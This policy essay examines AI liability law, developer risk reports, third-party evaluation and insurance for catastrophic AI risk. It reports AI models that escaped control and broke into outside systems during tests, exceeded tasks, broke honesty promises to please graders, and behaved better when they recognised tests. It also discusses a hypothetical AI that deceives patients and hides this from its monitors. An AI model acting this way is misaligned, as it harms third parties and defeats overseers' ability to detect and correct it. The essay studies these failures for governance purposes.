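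SB 53 lists a developer's loss of control of a model as a reportable incident, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener wrote and Newsom vetoed in 2024, had broader wording. It would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach met that last condition, but the state would not have had to prove deception or wait for an injury. New York's legislature passed similar wording in 2025, before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it into line with SB 53.

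Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Wiener was running for Congress in 2026 and had an interest in saying so, but the bill's text supports the claim. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits. An auditor might have noticed in June that agents were going online without permission, though OpenAI's own staff noticed this and let the test continue.

Industry pressure explains at least part of the high threshold. OpenAI and other large companies fought SB 1047, and eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind it hypothetical. Newsom, however, said he vetoed the bill in 2024 because a law aimed only at the largest models could create a false sense of security. KQED and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, both report that SB 53 became law only after its supporters weakened it to overcome industry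 opposition. A respectable argument for a high threshold is that a small agency could be overwhelmed by trivial reports, but this is less persuasive when the reports can be short. Even 80 short reports from one company would be manageable, and Arnold and Llerena would let developers group less urgent incidents into periodic reports.

The high threshold therefore looks more like a choice than a failure of foresight. Lack of foresight was a bigger problem for prevention, since no rule prohibited the particular mistakes OpenAI made in training and monitoring these models. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to be able to revise what companies must report as the agencies learn more about such failures, and to investigate when a report leaves questions open. Newsom's office defends SB 53 as a law designed to be updated, but the yearly review it requires concerns which models and developers the law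 covers, not the definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature would have to revisit that definition on its own initiative.

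## Anthropic's risk report and the limits of testing for misalignment

SB 53 relies on developers to notice when a model misbehaves. Critics of a legal approach argue that law can only follow technical work, because only technical work finds subtle failures before they do harm. Anthropic's 186-page assessment of the catastrophic risks from its own models, published in August 2026, is a good test of how well technical work finds such failures. METR, the nonprofit that had investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, reviewed the part on misalignment. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mostly for a reason that has little to do with safety training.

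### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic considered what a misaligned model could do inside a company that relies on it. It might plant flaws in code or quietly distort safety research, which could make later models harder to control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic's staff used heavily but the company did not plan to release. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low" as of 15 July 2026. It raised the rating from "very low" in February because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

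The most important of Anthropic's eight claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight on purpose. If that is right, Anthropic would probably have noticed a severely misaligned model. It had seen none among earlier models trained in similar ways, and its alignment tests found none. Models that its researchers deliberately trained to misbehave were easy to spot. Anthropic also monitors how its models behave when staff use them, and it expected to stop most misconduct before it led to catastrophe. It was less confident about a model that was severely misaligned in every setting without anyone noticing.

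Much of this argument relies on not having found anything, which is only reassuring if the tests would have found a problem. Let m be the chance, before testing, that a model has a severe hidden fault, and t the chance that a test reveals such a fault. If sound models always pass, the chance that a model has the fault despite passing is

m(1 − t) / [m(1 − t) + (1 − m)]

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a fault, and a test has a 50% chance of revealing the fault if it exists. One passed test lowers the chance of a fault to 5.3%. Four passed tests lower it to 0.7% if each has its own independent chance of revealing the fault. But if a model that can fool one test can fool them all, the chance stays at 5.3% after all four. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of weakness, noting that models may recognise tests more often, and hide misconduct better, than it believes.

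### Why METR agreed

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

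A model's limited capability is a good reason to believe it is safe today, but gives little reason to expect the next model to be safe. This argument also depends on measuring capability accurately. Anthropic admitted that it was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' capabilities.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in the argument but could not check the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

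An earlier case had already shown the problem with relying on a clean record. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's low estimate of the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. METR also doubted that alignment tests were sensitive enough, since a model might recognise that it was being tested. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system in January. This happened during a test, so it doesn't contradict the record of public use, but neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it when they judged the risk.

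### A problem the tests had already found

Anthropic first looked for incidents like this after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three break-ins and disclosed them on 30 July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, and that the company found the fourth incident only while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other case as severe.

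In all four incidents, a contractor had told the model it was in a simulation, then mistakenly connected the hacking test to the internet. A model that attacks a real company while believing the company is fictional has not clearly shown bad intentions. That excuse is weaker for a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both sets of tests ran without the filters that normally block hacking, so the 21% figure does not show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

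Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already found both problems through technical work and described them when it released earlier models, but it had not yet found a reliable way to train them out.

### Models that try to please the grader

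Reinforcement learning might teach a model to do what its developer wants, or to do whatever it predicts will get a high grade. Both models behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a capabilities training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

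| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, far too many for chance to explain the late version's gap. The researchers used documents because a model that reads about the grader's preferences in its instructions may treat the task as a test and choose the answer that looks best. They found a similar trend, of varying strength, across 14 coding evaluations where the disputed preferences were trivial, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, while their choices between other pairs of authorities changed little.

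The experiment does not measure how often a released model would lie to please a grader. OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, their beliefs were artificial, and safety training might have changed the result. The early version also broke its promise less than usual after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. The difference between the copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

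The study still gives reason to doubt alignment tests, because a model that seeks high grades (a reward-seeker) has an incentive to pass them. Safety training has a similar problem. If developers penalise such a model for lying, it may learn only that graders in that setting punish lies. Højmark and colleagues expect that the usual remedy, training on more varied situations, will not be enough, because a competent reward-seeker can score just as well in those situations.

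More varied training might even make things worse. In December 2026 van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

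Suppose a model practises one task 1,000 times. A trick specific to that task can earn rewards 1,000 times, and so can working out what the grader wants. If the model instead practises 100 tasks ten times each, each task-specific trick can earn rewards only ten times, but working out what the grader wants can still earn them 1,000 times. For the same reason, varied training should also spread good general habits, such as asking what the user really meant, as long as graders reward them. The framework therefore makes accurate grading more important, but it does not imply that varied training is a mistake.

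### Where safety training and filters have worked

Developers have greatly reduced many kinds of harmful behaviour. OpenAI, for example, has cut sycophancy and bad answers to people in distress. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes a case closer to misalignment, in which researchers trained o3 to reason about written rules against deception before acting. In tests designed to elicit covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

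Even 0.4% would mean 4,000 covert actions in a million such tasks. More concerning, the trained model recognised tests more often, and recognising a test made it behave better. Højmark and colleagues add that this kind of training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. The improvement was probably partly real and partly a response to being tested, and nobody has cleanly separated the two.

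Filters avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on the model's motives. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested filters against 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, though running the model took about 24% more compute.

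The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's admission in its August report that its filters against biological weapons had not run on these chats for eleven months. Contractors may be less likely than the public to want such weapons, but better filters would not have helped, because they were switched off.

Safety training therefore works best on behaviour that a tester can describe and a grader can recognise. It has a good record of stopping models from giving bad advice or helping with weapons, but its record is much less certain with a model that behaves well because it expects someone to check.

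### What a court would need

A court would be no better able than Anthropic to determine a model's aims. If the victim of a misaligned model sued for negligence, experts on reasonable care would have to cite the same immature tests. Anthropic could point out that METR, an outside expert, agreed in its review that the risk was low, while the victim could quote METR's view that the evidence was far from adequate.

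Even under strict liability, the victim would have to prove that the model caused the harm. That could be hard if the harm came from a subtle flaw that one model introduced into safety research and later models inherited. Better tests would therefore help courts as well as developers, so legal pressure in this area depends on technical progress more than its supporters tend to admit.

Technical work in turn depends on companies' own decisions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As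 an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This wait applies to internal use, which a licence to release a model would not cover.

Anthropic delayed training before anyone was hurt and without a court order. But smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix the weaknesses that METR identified.

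Anthropic can also change its safety commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an October exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of Encode. Calvin complained that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including its strict biological filters and the delayed release of Mythos. Both have a point, since Anthropic has given up revenue for safety but outsiders cannot make it do so again.

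### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

The developer's own employees are best placed to notice a weak test. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

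The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A developer has good reasons to protect some secrets, especially details that would help someone steal a model. But even if OpenAI was right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something awkward. SB 53 would not necessarily protect them, since its whistleblower clauses cover reports to managers and public authorities but not to a private evaluator such as METR.

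### Outside access that a developer cannot withdraw

Law could improve this situation even if no official can recognise a misaligned model. For example, Anthropic found the fourth break-in while preparing to show its records to somebody else. An auditor with access could likewise have checked whether the biological filters were running for every group of users, without needing a theory of how models think.

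Companies have begun to offer such access voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of misalignment risks from their internal AI agents, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October Anthropic went further and began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

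Anthropic can still withhold evidence from the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping rival developers, and it allowed METR to publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. The reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself considered open to several interpretations.

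In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the arrangement is inadequate because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges convincingly objects that a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. METR is still of some use, since it publicly criticised Anthropic's report while Anthropic held a veto, but the objection is a good argument for writing the evaluators' access into law.

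A statute could require developers to give qualified evaluators access, forbid them to revoke it in retaliation for a bad review, and protect employees who answer evaluators' questions. It could also let evaluators send redacted evidence to a regulator in confidence, to keep it from competitors. The developer would then no longer be the only one to see an uncertain warning, though the regulator would still have to decide what to do about it.

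### Whether fear of lawsuits makes developers less candid

When a developer discloses its safety failures, it gives plaintiffs evidence. Besides the missing filters, Anthropic's August report discloses direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists both among its topics. If one of the models involved later did serious harm, the victim's lawyers could use these disclosures against Anthropic, as Garcia used Google's research against Google.

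Fear of blame may already affect how companies describe incidents. Calvin complains about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from that position and named alignment problems as part of the cause. There is no evidence that lawyers shaped the letter, and companies also have political reasons to play down such events.

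Liability probably discourages testing more when the developer can't fix what it finds. Finding a fixable fault usually saves money, because the repair prevents both the harm and the lawsuit. If nobody knows how to train a fault out, the company must either hold back the model or release it with written proof that it knew of the danger. Hidden misalignment is often this kind of fault, so the threat of damages may discourage testing most where society needs it most. Strict liability weakens the incentive to avoid testing, because the company is liable whether or not it knew of the fault, but knowing can still expose it to punitive damages.

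Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by protecting people who report mistakes. In the United States, pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a confidential system that NASA runs. An equivalent for AI could bar plaintiffs from using an incident report as evidence if the developer filed it promptly, while leaving the developer liable for the harm. This protection should not cover a company that reports a danger and then ignores it. A legal duty to test would prevent developers from choosing not to look for problems, although they could still choose an easy test unless somebody else designed it.

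## Gabriel Weil's proposal for catastrophic risk

A legal duty to test would give courts better evidence, but no court can collect more than a developer owns. Ordinary damages therefore do little to deter a catastrophe whose harm would far exceed the developer's assets. Gabriel Weil accepts this limit, although he ranks liability above regulation and licensing. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. He would make developers pay for that risk earlier, after smaller accidents that they can afford.

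### Strict liability, insurance and punitive damages

The proposal starts with strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of someone blasting dynamite and a neighbour with a pet tiger, who must both pay for injuries they cause, however careful they were. Applied to frontier AI, the same rule would cover the decision to release a model at all, which negligence law rarely questions. Weil points out that when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk.

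Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with a minimum that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it found an affordable policy or persuaded investors to put up enough capital instead. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. It would work much like a licence, except that an insurer with its own money at stake would decide whether the model was safe enough.

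Because some harms are too large to insure, Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases, set high enough to reflect the catastrophe the developer risked. He was still advocating the same combination in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

### How large the punitive damages would have to be

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100m. But a developer with $10bn in assets can lose only $10bn, so its expected loss under ordinary damages is $1m, which leaves out the other $99m of expected harm.

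Suppose the same flaw has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident first. If a court then adds $9.9bn in punitive damages to the victims' compensation, the developer's expected bill rises by 1% of $9.9bn, which is the missing $99m. If the chance of the smaller accident is only 0.1%, the award would have to be $99bn, which the developer can't pay, so the scheme fails.

| Chance of the smaller accident | Punitive damages needed | Share of the missing $99m that a $10bn company would face |
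|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.99bn | All |
| 1% | $9.9bn | All |
| 0.1% | $99bn | About 10% |

In general, let p be the chance of the catastrophe, H its cost, A the developer's assets and a the chance of the smaller accident. The punitive damages needed are

p(H − A) / a

and the developer can pay them only if this is no more than A. Ignoring the victims' ordinary compensation, the smaller accident has to be at least (H − A)/A times as likely as the catastrophe. For the $10bn company, that is 99 times.

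The scheme works much better for the richest developers. A company with $500bn in assets would already have an expected loss of $50m from the catastrophe, so the award would need to add only another $50m in expected loss. Even if the smaller accident had only a 0.1% chance of happening, the award would be $50bn, which this company could pay. Investors valued Anthropic at $900bn in May 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. But a valuation mostly reflects expected future profits, so it could collapse if an accident forced the company to withdraw its models.

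No company could pay punitive damages large enough to cover the risk of human extinction. US agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10m. At $10m each, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected harm of $80bn, without counting future generations. If a related accident had a 1% chance of happening, the punitive damages for it would be $80bn divided by 1%, or $8 trillion.

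### Weil's formula

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky new drug. When honest recruitment goes badly, the system deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug causes 100 patients $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, so it awards each patient $20 million in punitive damages.

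This $2bn total is right only if the smaller accident was almost certain to happen. If the company had seen a 10% chance of it, the company would have expected to pay only $200m for a $2bn risk, and the award should have been $20bn. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula that could make this correction. A plaintiff's punitive damages are

N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

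N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. EP measures how much precautions against injuries like the plaintiff's also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is its average across all compensable injuries.

The result depends on what CT means. Suppose the smaller accident in the invented example does $10m of damage. Before release, a 1% chance of that accident is an expected harm of $100,000. With N at $99m and CT at $100,000, the formula gives the correct award of $9.9bn. But Weil also suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm a system has actually done. CT would then be $10m, the award would fall to $99m, and the developer would have expected to pay less than $1m. A statute would have to define CT as the expected harm before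 release, or the scheme would restore only 1% of the missing incentive.

Weil's proposal faces two other obstacles in American law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove against an AI developer. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. The second obstacle is the constitutional right to due process. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy it, and Weil's patients would receive 200 times theirs. In 1993, though, the court had upheld an award more than 500 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. Weil's argument is similar, but he would apply it to defendants who meant no harm, and they have a better case that such an award is unfair.

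### Whether tort law should lead

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law should support regulation rather than replace it. One advantage they see is that courts can judge each case on current knowledge instead of waiting for an agency to update its rules. Another is that companies find it harder to lobby courts in 50 states than one agency. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider it unfair, and that election interference may not injure anyone in a way a court can put a price on. They add that the experts who would testify about reasonable care often have professional and social ties to the companies.

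Weil's strongest reply is that no regulator can write rules that would guarantee safety, short of banning models above some level of capability, because nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable model safe. Rules can make a careless company adopt established practices, but they give it little reason to look for better ones. A company that pays for all the harm it causes, however, gains from every improvement it discovers.

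The two sides also disagree about innovation. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could stop developers from releasing models whose benefits to everyone else exceed their risks. Weil would subsidise those benefits instead of letting developers impose risks on other people. Subsidies are the better policy in principle, but they work only if the government pays them as reliably as the courts award damages.

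Their practical differences are smaller than this suggests. Van der Merwe and colleagues are open to compulsory insurance and to strict liability in some situations, and Weil wants legislation to establish his rules because courts would take too long. Relying on legislation gives up one of tort law's main advantages, that it already exists. If a legislature has to act either way, it is choosing between a statute that covers damages and insurance and one that sets safety standards.

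Weil thinks liability would be easier to agree on than regulation, because regulators need some consensus about AI risk before they can write rules, while liability adjusts to the harm that occurs. This is a good argument for ordinary damages, because a court can measure the victims' losses without a theory of AI risk. It doesn't work for the punitive damages he proposes, which depend on the probability of an event that has never happened.

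Weil accepts that liability would leave gaps. A victim might be unable to enforce a judgment against a foreign company, and a private developer may lack the means to stop a hostile government from stealing its model. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI responded by releasing a dangerous model too early, no court would hold Meta liable, because it would have contributed to the harm too indirectly. For this reason, Weil would consider regulating openly released models directly.

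### Dean Ball's objections

Besides objecting to the cost of tort litigation, Dean Ball worries that it leaves technical policy to judges and juries. They decide one case at a time, after the harm, so a developer can't be sure beforehand what the law will require. Ball also doubts that developers of general-purpose tools should be liable for whatever their customers do with those tools. Ball proposes instead that private bodies, under government supervision, set safety standards that developers could choose to adopt. Developers that did so would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse.

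Strict liability answers part of the first objection, because a developer no longer has to guess what a jury will consider reasonable. Weil adds, in reply to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, that strict liability avoids conflicting state requirements, since it requires companies to pay for harm without prescribing precautions. But Weil's punitive damages would make liability unpredictable again, because a developer would know that it had to pay but not whether a jury would choose $1bn or $10bn.

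Ball's objection about misuse is harder to dismiss. Almost any useful model can help a criminal, and a developer that had to pay for all such crimes might withdraw services that do far more good than harm. A negligence rule would be a compromise, making the developer pay only if it failed to install reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. American courts have applied this rule to other manufacturers, though some have rejected claims against gun makers even over foreseeable shootings.

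A conditional shield like Ball's also weakens developers' incentive to do better than the standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this could freeze safety practices while they are still immature. Ball's private bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature could, but developers would prefer the most lenient body unless the government removed it.

### If the smaller accident never comes

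Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if developers and their insurers expect no smaller accident before a catastrophe. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face suggests that smaller accidents happen when models escape control. Hugging Face could have claimed its costs, and a court could have added punitive damages for what the same failure might have done elsewhere. Deliberate misuse may give less warning. If a terrorist uses a model to make a biological weapon, the first successful attempt could be the catastrophe. Even if the police discover failed attempts, there may be no victim who could sue.

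Developers might also prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the larger risk. Suppose the $10bn company halves the chance of the smaller accident, from 1% to 0.5%, but the catastrophe remains just as likely. Because the accident is now rarer, Weil's formula doubles the award from $9.9bn to $19.8bn, which in principle keeps the company's expected bill for punitive damages at $99m. But the company has only $10bn, so its expected bill falls to $50m. If it eliminates the smaller accident altogether, it pays no punitive damages.

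The EP term in the formula addresses the same problem by concentrating punitive damages on accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe. If measures that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. Someone would have to estimate EP for each kind of injury, and it could depend on which fix the developer chooses. Training a model not to deceive trial patients might make it honest, which would reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might teach it to deceive only when nobody is likely to notice, which could increase that risk.

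Weil sees no strong reason to expect either a lack of smaller accidents or this mismatch between the two risks. His optimism about the mismatch seems misplaced when misalignment is hidden, given the experiments in which models behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested.

### Putting a number on the risk

A jury would also have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented event. Weil suggests that model evaluators break this estimate into steps. They might judge that a model has a 10% chance of being able to disable a power grid, and a 0.1% chance of doing so if it can. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10,000. Adding up the chances for each route to catastrophe the evaluators identify gives a minimum for the total risk, because they will have missed some routes.

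Small disagreements about these probabilities would lead to large differences in damages. In the invented example, an estimate of 1 in 1,000 from the victim's expert would justify an award of $99bn, while an estimate of 1 in 100,000 from the developer's expert would justify $990m. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report suggests that even honest experts with good access would struggle to narrow that range.

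Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. Elsewhere he limits that advantage, saying that the jury should estimate the risk from what the developer knew or should have known at the time, and that the accident should not raise or lower the estimate. The accident can only help experts decide which routes to catastrophe to examine. This rule is fair to developers, but few jurors could ignore an accident after hearing about it for weeks.

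A regulator often needs a much less precise estimate. Suppose a $5m safeguard would halve the risk of the $1 trillion catastrophe. The safeguard is worth its cost if that risk is above 1 in 100,000, so a regulator who believed the risk was 1 in 10,000 could have overestimated it almost tenfold and still make the right decision. The same error would make an award of punitive damages almost ten times too high.

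### Developers who doubt the risk

A developer that thinks catastrophe is impossible won't expect the related accident either, so the threat of punitive damages won't affect it. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a "winner's curse", in which the companies most eager to release models are those that most underestimate the danger. If three equally capable companies put the same risk at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the third is likely to release first, whatever the true risk is.

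Weil proposes compulsory insurance. The insurer would base the premium on its own estimate of the risk, so the developer would have to pay even if it believed there was no danger. Insurance could also help in the case with a 0.1% chance of a smaller accident. A developer with $10bn that couldn't pay a $99bn award could still pay a premium based on a 0.1% chance of one, which would be $99m plus the insurer's costs and profit.

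No insurer is likely to offer one company that much cover. The entire US nuclear industry's insurance arrangements provide roughly $16bn for an accident. California and New York also generally forbid insurers to pay a company's punitive damages, on the theory that the wrongdoer should suffer the punishment. Weil's compulsory insurance could therefore cover his punitive damages in those states only if the law treated them differently from other punitive damages.

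### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the company was taking too little care to begin with and the insurer does enough to outweigh the moral hazard.

A company may take too little care because it is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay all the damages it would owe. Limited assets can also slightly encourage care, because a company cannot lose in court what it has already spent on safety. If it has a 50% chance of an accident that would bankrupt it, a dollar of precaution costs it only 50 cents on average, because half the time it would have lost that dollar anyway. At a 1 in 10,000 chance, the dollar costs 99.99 cents, so the effect almost disappears for catastrophes.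 Trout cites studies of environmental damage which found that companies take less care when they cannot pay, and that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company has no reason to insure against damages it would never have to pay.

Trout expects insurers to make the biggest difference to rare, severe accidents that hurt people who aren't the company's customers, such as an AI model escaping during testing and attacking other companies' computers, because the market already gives companies some reason to protect their customers. In these cases, insurers can charge less for safer practices, make the company pay part of each loss, inspect its safeguards or refuse to insure it. An insurer that required working filters and checked them might have discovered that Anthropic's biological filters were off for some contractors, though probably only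 if it inspected every group of users.

Insurers can also improve safety by paying for research that no single company would fund. American car insurers jointly finance an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings. But critics of regulation by insurance cite cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged companies to meet requirements superficially and hide information. Competition could also recreate the winner's curse, since the insurer that most underestimates a model's danger will offer the lowest premium.

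An insurer that cannot tell safe developers from dangerous ones only spreads the cost of accidents, as insurance for doctors and company directors has sometimes done. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, because insurers would do the most good with catastrophic risks but have no past losses to estimate them from.

Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to carry insurance that covers only the catastrophes ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would provide it, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. A developer could not satisfy the rule by using an insurer that it alone owned. A mutual would give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' safety. No competitor could undercut it, although its members might still agree on standards that are easy to meet. Trout doubts that such an insurer would form unless the government required it.

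### What insurers cover

Many insurers are moving towards excluding AI harms from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader clause that excludes almost any use of AI from several kinds of professional and management cover.

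Some specialist insurers cover AI risks that others exclude. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 a start-up called Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI errors, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information. This cover suits a business that wants protection against ordinary AI mistakes, but it falls far short of what Weil's proposal would need. OpenAI reportedly had at most $300m of cover for new AI risks in late 2025, about 3% of the $9.9bn award in the example.

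An insurance exclusion does not necessarily make AI more dangerous. A developer without insurance pays for its own accidents, so it has a reason to prevent those whose damages it could pay. But an exclusion does not address harm that exceeds the developer's assets, and it leaves no insurer to inspect the developer's safeguards.

### What legislatures have done

The EU has gone furthest towards strict liability, though not specifically for catastrophes. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. In the cases against OpenAI, American courts are still deciding whether product liability law covers AI. Under the directive, a victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was negligent. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. Where technical complexity makes proof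 excessively difficult, they can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

The directive also ends member states' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability, but a company still can't pay more than it has. The directive provides for compensation, not punitive damages, and lets most defendants escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer could use this defence for hidden misalignment, the kind of problem for which Weil wants strict liability to encourage new research.

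A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for victims suing for negligence to obtain evidence and to link a company's fault to an AI system's output. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for something closer to Weil's proposal, with strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk AI. But the Parliament wanted to cap compensation for death or injury at €2m, which would be far too little for the victims of a catastrophe.

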